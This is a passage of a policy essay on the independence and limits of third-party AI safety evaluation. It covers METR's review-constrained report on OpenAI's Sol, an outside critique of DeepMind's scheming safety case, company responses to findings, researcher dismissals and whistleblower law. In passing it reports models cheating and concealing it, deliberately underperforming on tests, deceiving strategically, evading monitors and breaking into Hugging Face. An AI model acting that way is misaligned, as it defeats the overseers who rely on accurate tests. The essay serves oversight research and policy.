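METR described those conditions in a note at the top of its report and in a long footnote. It had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team required "review and approval" of the report.

METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review was meant to check for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety. It said the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or led to any other changes it considered problematic. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though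 it called the arrangement an excellent step forward.

The failure of METR's time-horizon measurement made OpenAI's right to block publication more important. If the measurement had been usable, METR could have based much of its conclusion on its own tests and published that part once the model was public. Instead it relied on scores that OpenAI had shared, and OpenAI was entitled to block the part of the conclusion based on them.

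OpenAI may have had wider control than METR's note suggests. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The excerpts require testers to submit publications for written approval, and they define confidential information to include the outputs of any model OpenAI has not released to the general public. Sol was still in its limited preview when METR's report appeared. If METR's agreement had the same terms, OpenAI could have held back even the three time horizons until the general release in July.

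OpenAI also described its review more broadly than METR did, saying that it checked publications for both confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy can protect readers from mistakes, but it also gives a developer grounds to dispute a statement about a test's limits. For example, "This test could not have detected deliberate underperformance" is a factual claim that a developer might sincerely believe is wrong. The contract allowed OpenAI to withhold approval, and METR had only an informal understanding to protect it against such a dispute.

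### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 already included a note on independence and introduced the checklist of assurances from OpenAI. The company answered, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR said the background information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations.

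Such answers cover dangers that a few weeks of testing would miss, and a developer that gives them in writing risks embarrassment if they prove false. But they come from the company being evaluated. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR printed a table of summarised assurances and said it had not independently verified them. One entry records only that OpenAI had shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions for the 20-hour ceiling, so readers did not know what that part of the argument was.

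OpenAI's review had also removed material from the GPT-5 report. On LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still need the checklist's exact wording to see what OpenAI had promised and what it had avoided promising.

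In its November 2025 note, METR called the work a "pilot". In June 2026 it changed that word to "evaluation" and kept the rest of the note almost the same. An arrangement METR had presented as an experiment was becoming routine on the same terms. METR also published less about the assurances. For Sol, it said OpenAI had updated its answers to a questionnaire but did not publish a table of them.

### Why evaluators depend on access

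This arrangement can affect what METR writes even if nobody at OpenAI threatens it. The need to stay on a developer's "good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan put it to Axios, is enough pressure. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator next time without giving a reason.

Evaluators also deal with the same companies again and again. Suppose that each evaluation leads to another with probability *r* as long as relations stay good. The evaluator can then expect

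*r* / (1 − *r*)

further evaluations, which is four if *r* is 80% and 19 if it is 95%. A harsh sentence about one model puts all of them at risk. The better the relationship, the more the evaluator has to lose, so a long partnership may make candour harder even as the two sides come to trust each other.

An evaluator that loses one developer has few others to work with. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023. Three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without their developers' involvement. METR wrote the other 12 in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and OpenAI's models appear in nine of those 12. Losing one of these two developers would deprive METR of about half of its opportunities to study the most capable models before release, whereas a financial auditor that loses one client usually has many others.

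The pressure can influence an evaluator long before a company reviews a draft. Staff may choose gentler wording or drop a test the developer would find intrusive, either without noticing or for the respectable reason that some access is better for the public than none.

OpenAI would also lose something by excluding METR. METR's time-horizon chart is among the best-known measures of AI progress, and METR's name makes a safety claim more credible. Journalists would probably notice if OpenAI excluded METR after an unflattering report. This gives METR more freedom than a small, little-known evaluator would have.

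METR's list contains no OpenAI model after Sol, although OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This is poor evidence of retaliation, because METR has limited staff and now proposes studying how developers use AI internally, which takes time away from testing individual models. But outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator is busy or a developer has stopped inviting it.

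### What METR's candour can and cannot show

METR's record counts against the idea that dependence has made it timid. It admitted that it could not measure Sol, described the model's cheating and concealment, and told readers not to rely on METR for formal oversight. None of this was flattering to OpenAI, nor was the last point flattering to METR. Transformer and The Decoder both led their coverage with the cheating and the failed measurement. OpenAI had approved the report, which shows that it will allow some embarrassing material to be published.

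The record provides much less evidence about what would happen to an alarming conclusion. METR judged GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol acceptable on the risks it assessed. Readers would have seen the same three reports whether OpenAI was willing to publish any conclusion or determined to block every conclusion that a model was too dangerous to release. Further reassuring reports would not settle which is true, however clearly they stated their limits.

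Readers also cannot judge an omission by the quality of what remains. METR might describe ten weaknesses of a test and leave out an eleventh because explaining it would reveal confidential information. The report would look unusually candid, and readers might trust it more than they should. An evaluator can reduce this problem by marking where material is missing, as METR did in a November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR states in that report that some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk were redacted.

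METR's statement that it made no problematic changes gives readers some protection. If OpenAI had insisted on softening a conclusion, METR could have deleted the statement without revealing any secrets, and a careful reader comparing the report with earlier ones would have noticed its absence. The statement does not cover anything that METR decided not to write. It also protects readers only if the report is published, and OpenAI could have refused to approve a report that relied on its confidential information.

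## The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, and whether criticism has effect

OpenAI could have blocked METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR relied on confidential information. Reviewers who use only published documents don't need the developer's approval, but they can examine only what the developer has chosen to publish. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues criticised a safety case that Google DeepMind had published voluntarily. They found its evidence too weak to support its conclusion and worried that saying so might lead developers to publish less.

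### The argument that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published its safety case on scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to comply. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had hidden aims. It did not try to show that the model had no such aims, which would be very hard to do.

DeepMind claimed that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment. DeepMind based this claim on a comparison with employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

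DeepMind then used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for this. The model scores best if it works out when it can break the rules without being caught. In one test of situational awareness, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and it can finish a longer task only by noticing the limit and changing the setting.

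DeepMind concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, and expected the same of its immediate successors for four months. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company repeated most of the tests that autumn. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges.

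Google also used the argument when outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. The company described this approach to misalignment as exploratory, but its conclusion depended on how well the tests measured those capabilities.

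### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Some had never worked on a safety case before.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method for safety-critical systems that Robin Bloomfield, one of the authors, had helped develop. Reviewers break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, then look for "defeaters", doubts that undermine a claim unless they are answered. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. They also made their own list of ways the model could cause harm and developed three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

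DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft. Barrett and colleagues thank the company for its help but do not report any reply to their criticisms.

### What the reviewers found

Some of the gaps concerned what DeepMind was claiming. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or say whether the "internal deployment" covered by the case meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The main claim covered all severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument covered only harm from scheming. DeepMind could fix most of this by rewriting the claim.

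The reviewers also disputed that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of erroneous orders and cost the firm more than $460 million. Neither failure required concealment, because the software had privileged access and ordinary controls failed. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary oversight does not always prevent such harm.

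The most serious criticism for DeepMind's conclusion was that its eleven situational awareness tests overlapped, so they provided less evidence than eleven separate tests would. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not complete a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. In a simplified example, if a model with dangerous situational awareness still failed each test half the time, it would fail all eleven independent tests only once in 2,048 attempts, but with three tests it would fail them all once in eight.

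Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. A model might fail the customer support test simply because it was bad at planning.

A model that fails the tests may also still have the ability they test for. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might underperform on purpose, but the reviewers found no measures to prevent or detect this. The tests recorded only what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model without situational awareness from one that had it and chose not to act on it. They also mostly examined the model in a single session, whereas a deployed model might learn about its situation from its tools, its memory or earlier conversations.

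The reviewers rated the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked them in real use. This means a model that was dangerous in deployment could have produced similar scores. The reviewers gave no numerical estimates because too much depended on subjective judgement.

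DeepMind could object that the reviewers held a research paper to the standard of a release decision. The reviewers openly say they did, and some of their criticism would be unfair if DeepMind had never relied on the paper's argument. But Google used that argument in its Gemini 3 Pro report, which weakens the objection.

A better objection is that part of the reviewers' standard is impossible to meet. They note that industries with severe risks typically have to show failure rates of around one in a billion, which nobody can do by testing alone. Every AI developer's tests would fail by that measure, so it cannot separate careful developers from careless ones. The finding about the nine similar tests is more useful, because DeepMind could respond by writing different tests.

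### The penalty for publishing the most

Barrett and colleagues warned that public criticism of a safety case might discourage developers from sharing others, and said they had tried to be constructive for that reason. They called DeepMind's tests thoughtful, commended its decision to release them openly, and described the gaps as typical of the field. They also recommended that companies, rather than named employees, sign such documents, because criticism can be uncomfortable to give and to receive.

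The reviewers put their bluntest judgement in a passage about how to organise a review, where it is easy to miss. They write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early. The abstract mentions only "substantive new concerns" that affect how far the case can support decisions. The gentle tone seems to have affected the emphasis more than the content, since the reviewers published a full list of their objections.

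The reviewers marked ten of the 20 defeaters on that list as doubts that DeepMind had already raised. For example, DeepMind had admitted that it had few human scores for comparison and that they were noisy. If DeepMind had left those doubts out, the reviewers might have found some of them anyway, but it would have taken more work.

A developer that publishes less gives critics less to examine. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes Google for giving only a quick summary of its frontier safety tests for that model. Readers can't tell from a summary whether nine of the tests were nearly the same. Google released the model before the review appeared, so the review cannot be why the summary was short.

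Publishing nothing also draws criticism. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and that critics considered this a breach of its public commitments. But a company can answer that complaint by publishing almost anything. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows how much companies' disclosures varied that summer. Google had a 17-page model card with a link to DeepMind's 45-page paper on stealth and situational awareness, while another developer had a 22-page technical report with nothing on safety evaluations. A company that wanted to minimise criticism would publish enough to avoid being accused of silence, but not enough for outsiders to check its reasoning.

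Google has not obviously retreated since the review. It published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. thezvi's post *Gemini 4 Argon* welcomes the report, which it says is 217 pages long, but criticises Google for scores that readers could not interpret and for choosing comparisons that favoured the new model. It also notes that Google could not rule out various thresholds. One long report does not show that the reviewers' fear was unfounded, because nobody knows what Google would have published without the review, and other companies might have drawn a different lesson from it.

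Developers still have a lot of choice about what to publish. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model needs a safety case only if it reaches one of the company's critical levels. If Google concludes that a model is below them, the framework does not require a structured argument for that conclusion, even though it depends heavily on how well the tests can detect a model that has reached one.

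### How often companies visibly respond

The penalty would be easier to accept if criticism clearly led to improvements. The reviewers had criticised DeepMind for not quantifying the remaining risk and for saying too little about internal use. Google published that framework on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. It made stealth and situational awareness, previously an exploratory topic, a formal level, and promised regular assessments of the remaining risk from models that reach it, including risks from internal use.

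DeepMind may have seen a draft of the review by then, but Google does not mention the review and may have planned the change long before. The reviewers had also noted that DeepMind tested whether Gemini could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports tests of that inclination, in which the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. Nothing connects this work to the review either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the criticism had any effect.

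Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for such connections across the field in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and counted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings, which concerned an identifiable model or developer and described what might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.

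They then looked for a company response to each of the 179. To count, a response had to be a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

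The study's main limit is that it leaves out private and unattributed fixes. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before release, but the study would count such a fix only if the company had publicly linked it to the finding. Companies may have reasons to keep quiet, such as not wanting to advertise a weakness or invite a lawsuit.

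The true response rate could therefore be much higher than the visible 14%. It would be about 31% if companies quietly fixed a fifth of the other 154 problems, and 57% if they fixed half. The study can't show which is closer. Some findings may also have needed no separate response, for instance if the company was about to replace the model. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently.

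The 179 findings were also all evidence of a hazard, so the study does not measure how companies respond when an evaluator writes "we could not tell." They probably respond visibly even less often to such results. Apollo's abstention, for example, did not stop the release of Claude Opus 4.6. When OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards because of doubt, the doubts came from their own staff.

### What this does to the incentive to be candid

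The earlier inequality for a self-interested evaluator left out the hope of making a model safer. With that hope included, candour pays if

*q* × *L* + *v* × *B* > *a* × *V*,

where *v* is the chance that candour leads to a fix and *B* is what that fix is worth to the evaluator. The other terms are as before: the expected loss from exposure on the left, and the expected loss of access on the right.

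In the invented example of the small non-profit, silence had an expected cost of $123,000 and candour an expected cost of $300,000. Suppose its staff would value a fix at $1 million. If they take the visible rate of 14% as the chance of a fix, the expected cost of silence, including the lost chance of a fix, rises to $263,000, and they are still better off keeping quiet. At 31%, it rises to about $435,000, and they are better off speaking up. The non-profit's decision can therefore depend on whether it knows about fixes that the public never sees.

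An evaluator that works closely with a developer may well know about the fixes it makes privately. External academics, funders and people considering a career in evaluation usually don't, and they may conclude that the work achieves little. Private fixes can make a model safer, but they don't encourage anyone else to be candid.

Evaluators who want visible results may look for more dramatic findings. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that frightening discoveries about new abilities appeal to the media and to founders, which pressures evaluators to prioritise them. Inconclusive results have little appeal. An evaluator with two weeks of access therefore has good reason to look for one striking failure rather than measure how likely its test is to detect a problem.

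If developers rarely respond to criticism, they may also be more willing to tolerate it. A developer has little reason to punish an evaluator for stating a test's limitations if the statement is unlikely to delay a launch. METR and Apollo Research may have been able to speak as plainly as they did partly because the companies expected to release their models anyway. If so, speaking plainly could become riskier for evaluators once it starts to influence decisions.

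The study does not show that companies ignored 86% of the findings, or that evaluation is useless. A developer may fix problems before outsiders arrive because it expects them to look. Criticism can also help people other than the developer. Anyone who has read the review of DeepMind's safety case, for example, knows to ask how many of a company's tests are really different from one another, whether or not Google ever responds to the review.

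Companies could publish their responses to criticism without revealing much secret information. DeepMind, for example, could publicly mark each of the 20 defeaters as fixed, disputed or accepted as a remaining risk. It has already done part of this work by raising ten of them itself.

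## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, and the protection of dissent

Google DeepMind could not fire the reviewers who criticised its safety case, because they were not its employees. Employees usually know more about a test's weaknesses and risk more by describing them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The three believe the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outsiders. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, an employee who wants to tell an outsider that a test was inadequate has little legal protection.

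### The dismissals

Tomek Korbak worked on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on alignment evaluations and took part in the same investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe these roles in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees.

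During the summer, some AI researchers feared that companies would build models that reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning, which would make them harder to monitor. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni wrote a proposal in August for companies to agree not to build such models. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it, and that he then gave a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, who was chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research at the time. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs from the break-in. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

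On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) gives the date as 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported the firings. The researchers and OpenAI have said only that the firings happened in the week before their public statements of 8 and 9 October.

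The three have described what OpenAI told them.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
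| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked the company to remove it, and opened one sensitive email by accident |

They published their letter on 8 October. It asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. It also asks for clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that a research leader at OpenAI had already told staff the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

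OpenAI replied publicly the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. The company said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It later told reporters that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

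*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking it to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them.

### What is undisputed, and what is not known

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three, that Korbak's job included dealing with METR, or that Korbak and Balesni used disappearing messages. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. OpenAI also says it did not object to Wang's access to the executive's inbox in itself, so outsiders are unsure which of her actions it did object to.

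OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the people who received it. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. OpenAI also has not published the rules it says they broke. It calls the rules clear, but the letter says staff were developing policies "in real time" during an investigation without precedent. Both could be true, because a general ban on sharing secrets can be clear even if it is unclear how the ban applies to an outside investigator.

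OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little, such as the privacy of former employees or the risk of a lawsuit. It had tolerated a good deal of criticism from these researchers. thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. That counts against the idea that OpenAI would fire someone for any criticism, but not against the idea that it was less tolerant of contact with outsiders. OpenAI could clarify one part of the dispute, without discussing anyone's conduct, by publishing its rules on outside contact from August and September.

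None of the three researchers has said that OpenAI fired them for calling a test inconclusive. Two other employees came closer to calling one inconclusive. According to the House Democrats' letter, they warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The letter, which cites the *New York Times*, says executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the account is accurate, the employees could speak up internally, but their warning did not change the schedule.

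### How unclear rules keep evaluators in the dark

An outside evaluator can see a test's results without knowing how good the test was. The developer's staff know which tasks they dropped because the software kept crashing, whether the model's training included similar problems, and which monitoring system was switched off the week of the test. Much of this is never written down in a document that an evaluator could request. Even when it is, the evaluator may not know the document exists until someone mentions it.

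Suppose, using invented figures, that eight employees know about a fault in a test and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has a 94% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal lowers each employee's chance of mentioning it to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 34%. If only two employees knew, it would fall from 51% to 10%. Fear therefore reduces the evaluator's chance by a larger proportion when few people understand the fault, as with a subtle flaw in a new test.

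This can happen whatever OpenAI's real reason was. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which of their own conversations are safe. Even if the three leaked secrets, OpenAI has not given enough detail for colleagues who have never leaked anything to be sure they are safe. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, and no survey of OpenAI's staff is available to check it. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

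Employees who have only doubts are likely to stop speaking up sooner than those who have proof. An employee who has seen a model help design a weapon may feel obliged to speak regardless of the risk. One who merely suspects that a test was too easy has less reason to risk their job, and can easily decide that somebody else will mention it.

A company can reduce the fear by stating what staff may share. When Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October, it told staff that they should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures. With such a list, employees need to check only whether a subject is on it. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors have no access to Slack and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new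 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

### From the "right to warn" to whistleblower law

Well before these dismissals, AI company employees complained about legal barriers to speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements, allow open criticism, and provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They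 also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did little to help them, because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An employee who says "our test cannot settle this" has an even harder problem, because they may be reporting only that nobody knows whether there is a danger.

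California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company's conduct is legal. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise the high threshold for such a risk, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, for example by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

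SB 53's special protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those staff can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators, so these protections probably wouldn't cover a message to METR about a weak test, even if they covered the same message to a manager.

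In the European Union, a 2019 directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and others who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. An employee may report internally or go straight to a public authority. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer punishes the employee after a report, it must prove that the report was not the reason.

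The directive protects people only if they report a breach or a reasonable suspicion of one. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, so a careless test may be a breach. This makes the EU rules more useful than SB 53, at least in theory, to someone reporting a poor test. They are less useful to someone who ran the best available test and still could not reach a conclusion. Most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where they may be unable to rely on European employment protections.

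The US has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent. The act was still pending on 5 November and will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then have majorities in both houses, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Grassley is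 a Republican, but his bill has supporters in both parties.

The table applies the three sets of rules to three things an employee might report to an authority. The answers are interpretations, since courts have had little chance to apply the rules to AI.

| What the employee reports | SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our test cannot settle whether the model is dangerous | Probably not | Only if the poor test may breach the AI Act | Probably not |
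| Our test cannot settle it, and the company has told the public that it did | Yes, if the statement about catastrophic risk is materially misleading | Probably, if the company has neglected its duty to assess the risk | Unclear |
| The model could help somebody kill hundreds of people, and the company is ignoring this | Yes | Probably | Yes |

An employee could argue that an unanswered question is a danger. In the first section's example, a model that passes a test with 20% detection power still has an 8.2% chance of having a dangerous capability, which is far from negligible if that capability could kill thousands of people. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal bill uses a "substantial and specific" danger standard that US law has long applied to government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. But in 2008, in a case about the chief of the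 US Park Police, a federal appeals court wrote that a danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions should not qualify. A company's lawyers would say that the danger left open by an inconclusive test is of this kind.

These laws therefore give employees a reason to exaggerate. A tester who writes "this model is dangerous" has a better claim to protection than one who writes "we cannot tell", even when the second statement is more accurate. Legislators could fix this by also protecting employees who reasonably believe that the evidence for a published safety conclusion is insufficient, whatever the model later turns out to be capable of.

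Even that law would mostly help people after they had lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can rarely tell a pretext from a valid reason, and a court may take years to decide. A procedure for recording disagreement before the decision would leave less to prove, because everyone would know what the employee had said and when.

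### How other fields record disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has developed two such procedures, described in its directives from the 2010s.

Non-concurrence applies to draft NRC documents, which several members of staff sign to show that they agree. Someone who disagrees can refuse to sign and explain why on a form. A supervisor adds comments, and the official responsible for the document has to answer the objection in writing before issuing the document. The official can still issue it unchanged, but the form stays in the record and the employee can ask the NRC to publish it.

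An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who objects to an established agency position can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC appoints a small panel to review it, and the employee can propose one of the members. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides the case. The employee can appeal the decision to the agency's leadership. The NRC has aimed for a decision within about four months. It publishes summaries of closed cases and can release the full file if the employee agrees.

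Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures. After new earthquake faults were discovered nearby, he argued that the plant's owner had not shown, in the way its licence required, that important equipment would survive an earthquake. A safety tester might similarly object that a danger had been ruled out on weak evidence. Peck filed his differing professional opinion in July 2013, and the NRC rejected his final appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout, but the published file let outsiders examine the arguments on both sides.

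NRC staff typically file only a handful of differing professional opinions a year, perhaps because managers settle most disagreements informally or because employees are afraid to file. The agency's own 2018 study of reprisal found that some people who had used its dissent procedures believed they had suffered for it. These reports don't prove retaliation, since managers may have had other reasons for giving a poor appraisal or denying a promotion. Still, a written ban on retaliation evidently doesn't convince everyone that dissent is safe, even at a public agency whose staff have civil service protection.

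The US Food and Drug Administration has published its reviewers' disagreement together with a decision. In June 2021 it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after only one of two large trials had suggested a benefit. The agency's published file includes its statistical reviewers' view that the trials did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. Doctors and insurers could read that view alongside the reasons for approval and decide how much weight to give it.

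### A dissent in a system card

An AI developer could adapt non-concurrence to its system cards. Before release, it would send each important safety conclusion to the people who ran the tests behind it and to any outside evaluator whose work it cites. Each would answer that the evidence supports the conclusion, contradicts it, or cannot settle it. The third answer is essential because, without it, a tester may approve a conclusion simply for lack of evidence against it.

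Anyone who disagreed would write a short explanation of what the test could have missed and what further evidence would help. For example, a system card might conclude from 100 clean runs that a model does not sabotage its developer's work. A tester could object that the model recognised the test in 90 of those runs, and offer to accept the conclusion after 100 clean runs in which the model did not recognise it. The executive responsible for the release would have to answer in writing, and the company would publish the objection and the answer beside the conclusion.

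The abstract of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card left out Apollo Research's refusal to assess the model, so readers could easily miss it. A system card should report dissent wherever it states the conclusion, including in the abstract, even if only in one sentence. It should also state how many people the company asked and how many gave each answer, so that readers can tell whether everyone agreed or the company asked nobody.

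The time limits would have to be much shorter than the NRC's. Outside evaluators sometimes have less than a week for a whole test, so a four-month review before a launch would be impractical. Two working days to write a dissent and two more to answer it would be realistic. The company could release the model with the disagreement unresolved, just as the NRC can issue a document despite an unresolved dissent. After the release, a panel including at least one person from outside the company could examine the objection properly and publish its findings within, say, two months.

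A company could publish dissents anonymously, but if only three people ran a biology test, their manager will probably guess who objected. It would help to ask everyone for their opinion by default, because dissenters would then be doing a routine part of their job instead of volunteering an objection. The company could also ask its board to review any dismissal, demotion or lost contract that affects a dissenter in the following year. It could still fire someone for real misconduct, but it would have to give the board specific reasons.

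### Safe harbour for outside researchers

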